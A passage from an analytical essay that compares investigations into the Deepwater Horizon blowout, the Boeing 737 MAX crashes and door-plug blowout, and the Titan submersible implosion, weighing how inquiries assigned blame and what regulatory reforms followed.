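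The House of Representatives voted 420 to 1 to give the Commission subpoena power, but Senate Republicans blocked the bill, so Bartlit's team relied on cooperation and could not question reluctant witnesses under oath. A federal court could, and in 2014 Judge Carl Barbier went further than the Commission had. He found BP grossly negligent and concluded that a wish to save time and money had driven some of its decisions. He assigned 67% of the fault to BP, 30% to Transocean and 3% to Halliburton.

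### How BP and the CSB explained the blowout

BP had published its own investigation in September 2010. It described eight failures, many in work by Halliburton or Transocean, and made 26 recommendations, but did not examine BP's budgets or senior management. Some of its technical conclusions also weaken the Commission's list. BP's investigators found that the gas had come up through the bottom of the pipe, so the missing centralisers had probably made no difference. If they were right, the decision to leave them out was evidence of how BP worked but had not caused the blowout. BP's explanation for Texas City had likewise covered only equipment, procedures and the people using them.

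The CSB took until 2016 to finish its investigation, partly because Transocean disputed its authority in court. It concluded that the drill pipe had buckled inside the blowout preventer. The preventer's blades had probably operated on the night of the accident, but they had punctured the bent pipe instead of cutting it and sealing the well. Preventers on other rigs could pass their tests and still fail in the same way.

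The CSB also examined the document in which BP and Transocean set out how their safety rules would fit together. It covered six personal safety matters, such as the height at which workers needed fall protection, and did not mention losing control of the well. On the day of the blowout, managers from both companies were visiting the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury serious enough to make someone miss a day's work. BP was still taking reassurance from low injury figures, as it had before the Texas City disaster five years earlier.

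### What the government and the industry changed

The Minerals Management Service had leased the seabed, collected the royalties and policed safety. A month after the blowout, the interior secretary, Ken Salazar, ordered it to be broken up. By October 2011 three bodies had replaced it: one for revenue, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) for leasing, and the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) for safety. The Commission had wanted a more independent safety regulator whose director served a fixed term, but the administration can still dismiss BSEE's director at will. The government also required offshore operators to have safety management systems but, unlike Britain, did not require the regulator to accept a safety case before drilling.

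The Commission asked the industry to create a safety institute modelled on the one that American nuclear power companies founded after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. That institute inspects and grades its members' plants, and a bad grade can raise a company's insurance costs. The Commission warned against giving the job to the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry. In 2011 the Petroleum Institute set up the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The centre shares data and sets standards for audits, but it lacks the independence the Commission considered essential.

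Congress did less. In July 2010 the House narrowly passed a bill that would have tightened drilling standards and removed the $75 million limit on a company's liability for spill damages, but the Senate never voted on it. Congress later raised inspection fees and, in 2012, sent most of the pollution fines to the Gulf states. The Interior Department could adjust the liability limit only for inflation, and raised it to about $134 million in 2014. BP had waived the limit and paid out tens of billions of dollars, more than a smaller company could have afforded.

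The main technical reform, the well control rule, took six years and has been under revision for much of the time since. Issued in 2016, it put the requirements for blowout preventers in one place and, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Tracker*, carried out recommendations from several of the investigations. BSEE loosened the rule in 2019, under orders from the first Trump administration to reduce regulatory burdens. BSEE's *Regulatory Reform* credits the revision to career engineers who had learned from applying the original. Under President Biden, the Interior Department, which includes BSEE, said the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions", and in 2023 it restored some of them. Neither account included a count of the accidents that the 2019 change had caused or prevented.

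In 2025 the second Trump administration ordered that the 2023 rule be suspended, revised or rescinded, as BSEE (2025) noted in its regulatory agenda. The proposal that followed in February 2026 was milder than the order. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulfur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2026) presents it largely as a clarification of reporting and record-keeping. One change would give companies 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer. The extra 30 days will seldom matter on the rig where the failure happened, because the crew already know about it, but they could matter on other rigs using the same equipment. A separate proposal from BSEE and BOEM would relax the rules for Arctic drilling, including those on real-time monitoring of blowout preventers.

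### Whether the first reforms failed or never reached the rig

The Baker panel's recommendations and Wilson's monitoring were mostly about refineries, and the penalties came from OSHA, which did not regulate drilling. BP ran exploration as a separate business under different executives. Even perfect compliance at all five refineries would not have strengthened the cement at Macondo, so the blowout cannot prove that the refinery reforms were badly designed.

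The Baker panel's narrow scope does not excuse BP's leaders. The panel addressed its first recommendation to the board and its last to the company as a whole, and it urged other companies to learn from its findings. BP could have applied those findings to its own rigs without being asked. The CSB had recommended that BP appoint a director with expertise in process safety. Frank Bowman, a retired admiral who had served on the panel, joined the board in November 2010, seven months after the blowout.

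BP had already failed to pass on lessons within its refining business. In 2000 its refinery at Grangemouth in Scotland had a series of serious incidents. British regulators told the company to measure process safety separately from injuries, and BP's own investigators found that short-term cost cutting had taken priority over safety. The chief executive promised staff that BP would learn from the incidents, yet after Texas City the CSB found that several managers, including senior executives, knew little about Grangemouth. BP's new management system was supposed to make lessons learned at one site binding on the others. The agreement with Transocean about fall protection suggests that it had not yet done so in drilling.

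It is harder to say whether BP was worse at this than its competitors. BP was one of the largest operators in the Gulf's deep water, so it had more opportunities for a blowout than most. The Health and Safety Executive's *Exploring the Relationships Between Corporate Governance and Safety* (2023), a study of ten major accidents, found boards that dismissed bad news, but it warned that companies without accidents may have the same faults and escape scrutiny.

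The refineries are the fairest test of the first reforms, and their record is mixed. None of the five has since had an explosion as deadly as Texas City's, but such explosions are rare, and BP sold Texas City and Carson in 2013. OSHA's 2009 findings show that important work was late even where the recommendations plainly applied. In September 2022 a fire killed two workers at Toledo, where operators had given some of the most worrying answers in the panel's survey 16 years earlier. The CSB found that liquid had overfilled a tower and flowed into equipment meant for gas.

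## Boeing's 737 MAX and its many inquiries, 2018 to 2026

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies airliners, lets manufacturers' employees do much of its checking, whereas the American regulators of BP's refineries relied on their own inspectors. Two new Boeing 737 MAXs crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Several inquiries then examined whether the FAA had delegated too much to manufacturers.

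The fullest account of how Boeing developed the aircraft is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after 18 months, five hearings, two dozen interviews and about 600,000 pages of records. Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The staff chose what to quote, but much of it comes from Boeing's own emails, minutes and presentations, which were not written for the committee.

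### How one sensor could bring down an airliner

The MAX is a re-engined version of an airliner the FAA first certified in 1967. Its new engines were too large for the old position under the low wings, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. In some conditions this made the nose tend to rise, and an aircraft whose nose is too high can stall. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down without any command from the pilots by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

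MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air. The MAX had a sensor on each side of the fuselage to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. Boeing's first version also required an unusually high g-force before it would act. In March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to slower flight, where that force is absent, so it dropped the g-force requirement, and one wrong sensor reading could then activate the system. Boeing also let MCAS move the stabiliser about four times as far. If the pilots used their trim switches to bring the nose back up, MCAS paused for five seconds and then pushed it down again.

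On 28 October 2018 a mechanic fitted a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air with a refurbished sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS activated on the next flight, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely, but the captain did not mention the stabiliser or the switches that cut its power in the log. The next day's crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

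On the Ethiopian Airlines flight, the left sensor failed just after take-off and MCAS activated four times. The pilots cut the power to the stabiliser, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn it back by hand. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board.

### The same crashes in six inquiries

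Under international rules, the country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the country that built it takes part. Indonesia's transport safety committee reported a year after the crash and listed nine contributing factors without ranking them. They included Boeing's assumptions about pilots, the reliance on a single sensor, the omission of MCAS from the manuals, a miscalibration at a Florida repair shop, the incomplete log and the crew's difficulty managing so many alerts. An unranked list doesn't single anyone out for blame, but it fits the evidence, since correcting any of several of these faults would probably have saved the aircraft.

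In their final report of December 2022, Ethiopia's investigators blamed the crash almost entirely on MCAS. America's NTSB agreed that MCAS had pushed the nose down but disputed that this made the aircraft unrecoverable. According to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*, the board wanted the report to also cover the crew's response, their management of engine thrust and the airline's training. France's investigation agency, the BEA, made a similar objection. Both agencies held that the Ethiopians had ignored or suppressed information from the flight recorders, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

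They also disagreed about why the sensor failed. The Ethiopians thought "production quality defects" were the probable cause, while the Americans and the French concluded that a bird had hit it, as AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* reports. The Ethiopian bureau left the NTSB's comments out of its report, so NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of publishing them itself. A month later NTSB (2023) added more objections, saying that the final report contained material the agency had no chance to review.

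Several of these investigators had a stake in the findings. Ethiopia's government owns the airline and runs the bureau that investigated it. The NTSB represents the country where the aircraft was built, and Boeing's engineers advise it. The French objection is harder to attribute to national interest, because Boeing's main rival, Airbus, is based in France.

Even so, showing that a crew could have recovered does not show that a typical crew would have. Three crews are known to have faced a false MCAS activation, and only the one with an extra pilot in the cockpit survived. The NTSB had itself explained part of the difficulty in September 2019, when it reported that Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to the stabiliser moving, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor sets off.

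Two other inquiries had narrower aims. The FAA invited nine foreign regulators and NASA to join a Joint Authorities Technical Review of how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. They reported in October 2019 that Boeing had described MCAS piecemeal across many documents, and that the FAA knew too little about it to judge Boeing's work independently. The Justice Department conducted a criminal investigation. In January 2021 it charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but suspended the prosecution, and Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it as compensation to airlines.

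| Inquiry | What it examined | What it emphasised |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesian investigators, 2019 | The Lion Air crash | Nine factors, involving Boeing, a repair shop, the airline and the crew |
| Ethiopian investigators, 2022 | The Ethiopian Airlines crash | MCAS and a defective sensor |
| NTSB, 2019 and 2022 | Boeing's safety assumptions, then the Ethiopian findings | Unrealistic tests of pilots' reactions; later also the crew and airline |
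| Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019 | Certification of the flight controls | Fragmented documents and an ill-informed regulator |
| House committee, 2020 | Design, certification and oversight | Commercial pressure, concealment and weak regulation |
| Justice Department, 2021 | Possible crimes | Two pilots at Boeing who misled the FAA |

The last two rows conflict most directly. A fraud charge requires particular people who meant to deceive, and prosecutors identified two technical pilots. They said the misconduct was not pervasive and that senior managers had not facilitated it. But the House committee concluded that one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, had acted on an implied message from management. It found that Boeing had given his team an award for helping to develop pilot training that needed no simulator. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022. In 2024 prosecutors decided that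 Boeing had broken its agreement with them by failing to run an adequate compliance programme, but they later settled again, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025.

### Airbus, Southwest and the flight simulator

The committee began its account of commercial pressure with Airbus's launch of the A320neo in December 2010. This was an existing airliner with new engines that were expected to be up to 15% more fuel-efficient. A month later James Albaugh, the head of Boeing's airliner business, told employees that he did not expect to re-engine the 737 and that the right answer was probably a new small aircraft. That spring, American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned the company that it was about to order hundreds of Airbuses. By the end of August Boeing had launched the re-engined 737. An analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion,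 compared with $10 billion for a new aircraft. Judging by the dates, competition almost certainly changed Boeing's plans, but this does not show that the new plan was unsafe, since Airbus had also re-engined an old design.

The committee used pilot training to link the pressure to particular decisions. Airlines would save money if pilots of the previous 737 could switch to the MAX after a short computer course, without simulator training. In December 2011 Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so Boeing stood to lose between $200 million and $391 million on that contract alone. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

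In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for synthetic airspeed, a computed check on the speed instruments that the Boeing 787 already had, because of the cost and the risk that it would lead to simulator training. That June, more than five years before the first crash, employees discussed how to describe MCAS. The minutes record their concern that if they emphasised it as a new function "there may be a greater certification and training impact", and their plan to call it an addition to an existing system. Few inquiries find a commercial motive written down by the people making the decision.

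On 30 March 2016, hours after Boeing's managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Forkner asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The committee said it was unclear whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request. A year later Forkner wrote that Boeing would go "face to face with any regulator" who tried to require simulator training, and he persuaded at least one airline not to require it.

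Boeing's mistaken assumption that pilots would quickly correct a false activation explains the single sensor better than the training target does. The aircraft already carried a second sensor, and connecting it to MCAS would probably not have required simulator time. Federal guidance allowed four seconds for pilots to respond, but in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Boeing repeated this finding in at least six internal documents but did not reanalyse possible failures after making MCAS more powerful. Teal said he had not known about that test, the single sensor or the repeated activations when he approved the redesign. If so, he cannot have weighed those dangers against the schedule, though pressure may have affected what his engineers told him.

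Some of the committee's other evidence shows only that Boeing cared about time and money. Managers put a countdown clock in their conference room, cut 2,000 hours from the planned testing of the electronics, and gave Teal restricted stock options after the first flight. Any manufacturer has deadlines, and the committee did not trace a fault in MCAS to the clock or the reduced testing.

Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, told the committee that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. The company said that no rule had required it to give the FAA the documents describing the ten-second test. In January 2019, after the first crash, it still said it had valid reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training manual. It blamed a supplier for software that, on more than 80% of MAXs, had disabled a warning that the two sensors disagreed. The committee replied that Boeing had tested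 and approved that software in 2015. Boeing noticed the fault in August 2017, but it postponed the repair until 2020 and kept delivering aircraft without telling the airlines.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

Under delegated certification, a regulator lets a manufacturer's staff approve parts of its product on the regulator's behalf. The FAA has done this for more than 50 years, because it has few engineers and a manufacturer's staff know the aircraft best. Its system for authorising whole organisations has been fully in operation since 2009. Boeing selects and pays the employees who serve as authorised representatives, but they act for the FAA when they check designs and tests against its rules. The FAA should approve novel and safety-critical items itself.

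The FAA had delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks (32%) to Boeing in 2013 and 79 of 91 (87%) by November 2016. The later share was not unusual, since four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft in 2018. Which tasks the FAA kept matters more than the share it delegated. Neither Boeing nor the FAA had classified MCAS as safety-critical, so the system for sending dangerous items to government engineers missed it.

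The House committee documented four instances in which the regulator's representatives at Boeing failed to pass on important information to it. In 2015 one asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In 2016 one raised concerns about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation, and colleagues discounted them. Not every instance broke a rule. Raising a concern with colleagues might be enough for an ordinary engineer, but the regulator depends on its representatives to report such concerns to it as well.

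A whistleblower gave the committee an internal Boeing survey from November 2016, which more than 520 members of the company's certification organisation had answered. Of the representatives who replied, 39% had perceived "undue pressure", four-fifths of them more than once. In the same survey, 29% were worried about what would happen to them if they reported it. When committee members raised the 39% figure, Muilenburg answered that 97% understood how to report pressure, though someone can know the procedure and still be afraid to use it. Boeing's chief engineer pointed to audits and training for managers.

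This survey dates from before the accidents, unlike the Baker panel's at BP, but it too lacks a comparison with other companies. In a draft survey of February 2020, 56% of the FAA's certification employees said outside influence was too strong and was affecting safety, though they knew about the crashes by then.

The FAA's decisions after the Lion Air crash did not depend on delegation. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the MAX keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The decision is easier to understand because 15 crashes over decades meant a small risk in any few months, but the MAX had already had one fatal crash in its first 17 months of service, when few were flying. The FAA grounded it three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done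 so.

### A warning from the factory

In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the Renton factory near Seattle, emailed the head of the 737 programme to say that "all my internal warning bells are going off". He was hesitant about putting his family on a Boeing aircraft. The factory had built 42 aircraft a month in 2014 and would reach 52. Parts arrived late, more than three dozen unfinished aircraft stood outside, and exhausted employees were doing jobs out of sequence. Pierson wanted to stop the production line. He testified that when he told his superior the military would halt work over such problems, his superior replied that the military was not a profit-making organisation.

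After the Lion Air crash, Pierson wrote to Muilenburg, Boeing's lawyers and the whole board. Muilenburg told the committee that Boeing had looked into his concerns and added quality checks, but had not slowed production. Boeing reduced the production rate only after the second crash.

The committee found no evidence that the factory problems Pierson identified had contributed to either crash. The Ethiopian investigators' theory that a sensor was badly made would connect production problems to a crash, but the American and French investigators rejected it. Pierson's warnings therefore show that managers kept up production despite a serious objection, but they do not explain why MCAS failed.

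### The 2020 law and the expert panel

Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* in December 2020, a month after the FAA let the MAX fly again. By then Boeing had made MCAS compare both sensors and limited it to one activation per event, and it had recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. The law addressed how Boeing and the FAA had missed the danger:

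- Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that move the controls without a pilot's command.
- The FAA must check assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of a critical design feature.
- The FAA approves each person whom a manufacturer chooses to act for it, and can penalise managers who interfere with them.
- Large manufacturers must have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and controlling hazards.

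These rules are easy to check, like the guidance on trailers after the Texas City explosion. But they don't change the basic arrangement, in which Boeing employs the people who approve its work.

The law also required an expert panel to study safety culture at manufacturers with delegated powers. The panel included Javier de Luis, an aerospace engineer whose sister died in the Ethiopian crash. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents and interviewed over 250 people. In February 2024 they reported a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees on safety. Many employees doubted that they could report problems without retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the supervision of its FAA representatives, which made interference harder. But managers could still punish the representatives through pay and furlough rankings.

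The panel made 53 recommendations. Its remit did not include particular accidents, so it could not say whether fear of retaliation had caused one. But it had been working for ten months when Boeing's next serious failure occurred, so hindsight influenced it less than it influences most inquiries.

### Four missing bolts

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills the space for an emergency exit an airline does not need, blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at nearly 15,000 feet. Nobody died. The four bolts that should have held the plug in place were missing. Workers at Renton had opened it the previous September so that others could repair damaged rivets, but they had not made the required record of its removal, so nobody knew to inspect it after it was closed.

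In June 2025 the NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for factory staff who removed parts. It named the FAA's ineffective surveillance as a contributing factor. The board never identified the people who left out the bolts, but it could still attribute the failure to Boeing, because the company's instructions for removing parts had been unclear for at least ten years and earlier corrections had not worked. Boeing's failure also led unusually directly to the accident, since a proper record would have triggered an inspection, and an inspector would almost certainly have noticed that four bolts were missing.

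The NTSB's finding makes Pierson's warnings about the factory look more prescient than the House committee could have known. The plug was opened there for repairs late in assembly. The finding shows that improved flight software and a new certification law had not fixed the production line, but it does not strengthen his suspicions about the two crashes, which involved a different fault.

### Boeing's powers in late 2026

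After the blowout, the FAA capped production of the MAX at 38 a month, and in October 2025 it raised the limit to 42. Few reforms in these cases act so directly on production pressure, since managers cannot push workers towards a rate the regulator forbids. A new 737 assembly line came into use in November 2026, but *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026) reports that Boeing must still complete an FAA audit before it starts deliveries and speeds up production.

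Boeing has also regained the delegated authority to certify that a new aircraft matches the approved design and is safe to fly, which is required before it enters service. FAA inspectors took over this job for MAXs in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 the FAA let Boeing do it in alternate weeks. *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* (Walsh, 2026) reports that the agency restored the authority in July 2026 after an eight-month safety review. These checks can catch a missing bolt but would not have caught MCAS, because it was part of the approved design.

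The 2020 law also set a two-year deadline after which the FAA could not certify an airliner without a modern system for ranking cockpit alerts. The MAX lacks one because Boeing persuaded the FAA during certification that installing one would be impractical and too expensive. Two versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted them. In return, it required Boeing to add a further check on the angle of attack and a way for pilots to silence false stall warnings.

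The FAA certified the larger of the two, the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026, and Boeing (2026) lists the enhanced angle-of-attack system among its features. In December, Johnsson and Slutsken (2026) reported in *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10* that Canada expected to approve the aircraft within weeks. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* that the American approval also triggered safety requirements for the rest of the MAX fleet. Under the 2022 exemption, airlines have three years from the American approval to modify the MAXs they already fly, so some may fly without the extra check until October 2029, eleven years after the Lion Air crash.

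## The Titan submersible and a company outside regulation, 2023 to 2025

OceanGate, a small company in Everett, Washington, took paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic in the Titan, a submersible that no outside body had approved. Boeing, by contrast, could not deliver an airliner until the FAA had certified the design, even if Boeing's own employees did much of the checking. On 18 June 2023 the Titan imploded about 3,350 metres down, killing all five people on board, including the pilot, Stockton Rush, who was OceanGate's chief executive and co-founder.

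Three inquiries followed. The U.S. Coast Guard convened a Marine Board of Investigation, which held nine days of public hearings. Its *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) puts OceanGate's engineering first among the causes, but also lists the company's "toxic safety culture". The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) gives the probable cause as an inadequate engineering process, with weak regulation and misread sensor data contributing. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada also investigated, because a Canadian ship had towed the Titan to the site, and published its *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* in June 2026.

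### A hull that no outsider had approved

Deep-diving submersibles usually carry people in a sphere of steel or titanium, because a sphere spreads the pressure evenly. OceanGate wanted room for five, so it built a carbon-fibre cylinder eight feet long and five inches thick, glued to a titanium ring at each end. The TSB found no other crewed deep-ocean submersible with carbon fibre in its pressure hull. The material consists of bonded layers, which can separate inside the wall, where nobody can see the damage.

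OceanGate scrapped its first hull after a pilot found a crack in 2019. The second hull made only 11 test dives, none deeper than 170 metres, before it took customers to the Titanic at about 3,800 metres. The company's published total of dives included 49 dives made with the scrapped hull.

Shipowners commonly pay a classification society, a private body, to check a vessel's design and condition against published rules. Rush said that such societies held back innovation. In 2019 the Bahamas told OceanGate that it would register the Titan only if a society had classed it. OceanGate did not pursue the matter, and no country ever registered the vessel.

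American rules required the Coast Guard to inspect any submersible carrying even one paying passenger. But Coast Guard policy limited inspected passenger submersibles to 150 feet, about as deep as emergency scuba divers can go. Research vessels faced much lighter oversight, and OceanGate had tried to qualify its earlier submersibles as research vessels by calling its customers "citizen scientists" and later "mission specialists". It did not apply for the Titan to be classed as either a passenger submersible or a research vessel. An employee who was also a Coast Guard reservist warned Rush in 2017 that the planned dives would be illegal. The reservist testified that Rush intended to work in international waters and said he would buy a congressman if the Coast Guard confronted him.

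### The bang on Dive 80

OceanGate monitored the hull with two sets of sensors. Strain gauges measured how much it deformed, and acoustic sensors picked up the sound of cracking fibres. Rush said the acoustic system would give ample warning, but according to the TSB, OceanGate had never tested whether a pilot would have time to surface. A University of Washington engineer testified that the readings could show, between dives, whether the hull needed an inspection, but that the system was not meant to predict a failure during a dive.

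On 15 July 2022, as the Titan neared the surface at the end of Dive 80, people on board and in a small boat nearby heard a loud bang. The working acoustic sensors registered a spike, and some strain readings shifted in a fraction of a second. An undamaged hull deforms in proportion to the pressure, so a graph of strain against depth is a straight line. On the next three dives, the line curved at depths under about 500 metres. The Marine Board and the NTSB concluded that layers of carbon fibre had probably separated.

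OceanGate's engineering director noticed the shift in a few sensors' readings and told Rush. Staff looked over the outside of the Titan, but a coating covered the hull and a liner hid most of the inside. Rush decided that the submersible had probably moved in its frame, and the dives continued. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which concealed the shift.

That change is easy to see now that investigators know which graph to draw, but Rush had often described a simpler test in advance, saying that noise from a hull that had previously gone quiet would be a warning. The hull went quiet during the 2021 dives and became much noisier in 2022, and OceanGate's log recorded the increase. The Marine Board could therefore fault him by his own standard, without relying on anything learned after the implosion.

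The inquiries disagree more about the following year. The Titan spent most of the winter uncovered in a car park in Newfoundland, although the storage site had offered a cover for $1,750. In 2023 OceanGate chartered a cheaper support ship and used it to tow the Titan more than 2,900 nautical miles. The Marine Board concluded that frost and towing had probably weakened the hull. The NTSB said the origin of the later damage was unknown. A study for the TSB found that towing alone was unlikely to have harmed a sound hull, though it might have worsened existing damage. The evidence that OceanGate should have retired the hull after Dive 80 is therefore much stronger than the evidence that saving money on a cover or a ship destroyed it.

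### How the Marine Board established a toxic culture

The easiest way to check claims about OceanGate's culture is to compare its written procedures with its practice. Only four of the 155 pages in its safety manual dealt with diving.

| OceanGate's procedure | What the Marine Board found |
|---|---|
| The mission director could cancel or change an unsafe dive | In 2021 Rush overruled a mission director who wanted the crew to drop a weight tray, because OceanGate had no spare |
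| A director of safety ran the safety programme | Investigators could not identify anyone in the post; several employees assumed it was Rush |
| Three "strikes" cancelled a dive | No dive had been cancelled this way, and staff did not know how Rush scored the risks |
| Staff reported incidents | Nobody filed a report when the Titan caught on the Titanic's wreckage during Dive 80 |

Rush also once had the 3,500-pound front dome fastened with four bolts instead of 18 "because it took less time". The bolts sheared as the crew hoisted the Titan aboard its support ship, and the dome fell off.

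There is also concrete evidence that OceanGate was under financial strain. Rush lent the company $1.85 million between June 2022 and May 2023, and OceanGate asked employees to go without pay for a time. It had spent customers' advance payments on running costs, so it needed to keep diving to meet its obligations. The engineering director left in early 2023 because, he testified, safety "was being compromised way too much".

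Rush did not replace him. The Marine Board infers that Rush wanted nobody in a position to block the 2023 expedition. An earlier engineering director had already refused to approve an expedition, in 2019, and the extra tests that resulted revealed the crack. But the company was struggling to pay its staff and may have been unable to afford a replacement.

OceanGate dismissed that earlier engineering director soon after the discovery of the crack. In 2022 a contractor raised several safety concerns, including the bang on Dive 80. A director told her she had a bad attitude and lacked "an explorer mindset", and the company sent her home before her contract ended. Several former employees said they had learned that they could lose their jobs for objecting.

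Fear of dismissal does not fully explain why the Titan dived in 2023, because Rush already knew about the bang and the changed readings. OceanGate had nobody with both the expertise to interpret the data and the authority to stop the dives. The TSB attributes this to the loss of experts, some of whom left after their safety concerns met resistance. It also blames confirmation bias and groupthink, the pressure to agree within a team. Confirmation bias fits Rush's explanation of the bang. Groupthink fits less obviously, since so many people at the company objected, but it may describe those who stayed.

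### Where the whistleblower's complaint stopped

The most formal objection came from David Lochridge, the director of marine operations and an experienced submersible pilot. On 18 January 2018 he submitted an inspection report on the first Titan, listing 26 components that needed correction or further attention. The next day he argued for more hull tests at a two-hour meeting, which Rush recorded. Rush said that Lochridge's view of the correct method was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". Four days later OceanGate dismissed him in a letter that gave their impasse over the hull as the reason. The recording and the letter are better evidence of motive than former employees' memories.

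On 6 February Lochridge complained to OSHA, the workplace regulator, under the Seaman's Protection Act, which bars retaliation against seamen who report safety problems. OSHA could investigate his dismissal, but the Coast Guard was responsible for the vessel's safety. On 26 February an OSHA investigator emailed a Coast Guard official who had previously handled such cases. Forensic examiners later determined that the official never received the email, so it never reached the person who had taken over the job. Other OSHA emails to the same official had arrived and been passed on. The examiners found no later trace of the case at the Coast Guard except in lists that OSHA sent in August 2019, one of which showed it as settled.

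OSHA collected evidence from both sides but never began its investigation, because the investigator had a large backlog. In June 2018 OceanGate sued Lochridge, accusing him of, among other things, giving OSHA confidential information. The investigator considered the lawsuit "a big red flag". Washington state then had no law against suits meant to silence critics, because its supreme court had struck down the old one in 2015 and legislators did not replace it until 2021. Lochridge withdrew his complaint in December 2018, citing the emotional toll and the lack of progress.

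Experts outside the company had no more success. More than 20 submersible professionals signed a letter in 2018 urging Rush to follow industry practice. Their professional society decided its rules did not allow it to send the letter officially, but Rush received a draft and telephoned the society's submersibles chairman to complain.

The Marine Board called the whistleblower case a missed opportunity, and wrote that early government action "may have" led OceanGate to comply or give up. The Board was right to be cautious. The lost email could have saved the Titan only if the Coast Guard had investigated the vessel as well as Lochridge's dismissal, and had kept up the pressure when OceanGate built a second hull and went to sea from Canada. Lochridge never contacted the Coast Guard directly, but it already knew OceanGate well. Between 2010 and 2012, local Coast Guard offices had given the company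 conflicting answers about whether its customers counted as researchers, and OceanGate had moved its operations to the more permissive districts.

### How much of the blame belongs to Rush

Haddon-Cave named ten people in the Nimrod Review, whereas the Marine Board's account of OceanGate names Rush but identifies his colleagues by job title. The Marine Board would have recommended that the Justice Department consider a criminal investigation if Rush had survived. He could not give his side, and former colleagues had reasons to attribute decisions to him. According to Lochridge, for example, the engineering director who later opposed the 2019 expedition had himself been hostile to earlier safety concerns. The Marine Board treats OceanGate's directors as figureheads whom Rush sidelined, but directors can demand information even if nobody offers it, so the same evidence could support criticism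 of them.

The investigators also lacked some records. All 26 hearing witnesses appeared as requested, and OceanGate, which has since stopped operating, cooperated. But foreign citizens held video that the Marine Board could not subpoena, and OceanGate could not find any of the 12 incident reports mentioned in its maintenance log. The computer holding the 2023 sensor data was too damaged to read, so nobody knows what the sensors recorded on the last five dives.

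Even so, blaming the chief executive is easier to justify here than at BP or Boeing, although he did not decide how governments supervised him. Rush ran the company, often piloted the submersible, acted as its safety officer and personally chose what to do about the bang.

The Marine Board found that the Coast Guard's guidance on submersibles dated from 1993, that its inspectors lacked expertise, and that its local offices applied the research exemption inconsistently. It listed inadequate regulation among the causes, but found no contributing misconduct or negligence by Coast Guard personnel. The NTSB separately concluded that weak regulation contributed, which is useful support because the Coast Guard was investigating itself.

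Canada's failure was similar. Transport Canada, which regulates marine safety, knew the Titan was operating from St John's but assumed that oversight was adequate because the support ship was certified. Fisheries officials had raised safety concerns among themselves, but the TSB found that departments shared too little information for marine safety staff to assess the risk.

Stricter rules alone might not have stopped Rush, who already knew he was breaking some. The Bahamas had a clear requirement, and he went elsewhere. A rule would have had to apply to the Titan wherever it operated, and someone would have had to enforce it.

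### Rules for a vessel between regulators

The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) counts 17 safety recommendations, while the report itself numbers 14, plus two administrative ones. The main kinds are:

- ending the research-vessel exemption for submersibles and inspecting them as passenger vessels
- requiring American submersibles that carry anyone but the owner to meet a recognised classification society's standards, wherever they operate
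- registering commercial and scientific submersibles federally
- updating the 1993 guidance with the industry, and adding experts on novel vessels
- agreeing with OSHA on how to share and investigate whistleblower complaints
- requiring voice communication, dive plans and emergency plans, and reviewing underwater rescue capabilities
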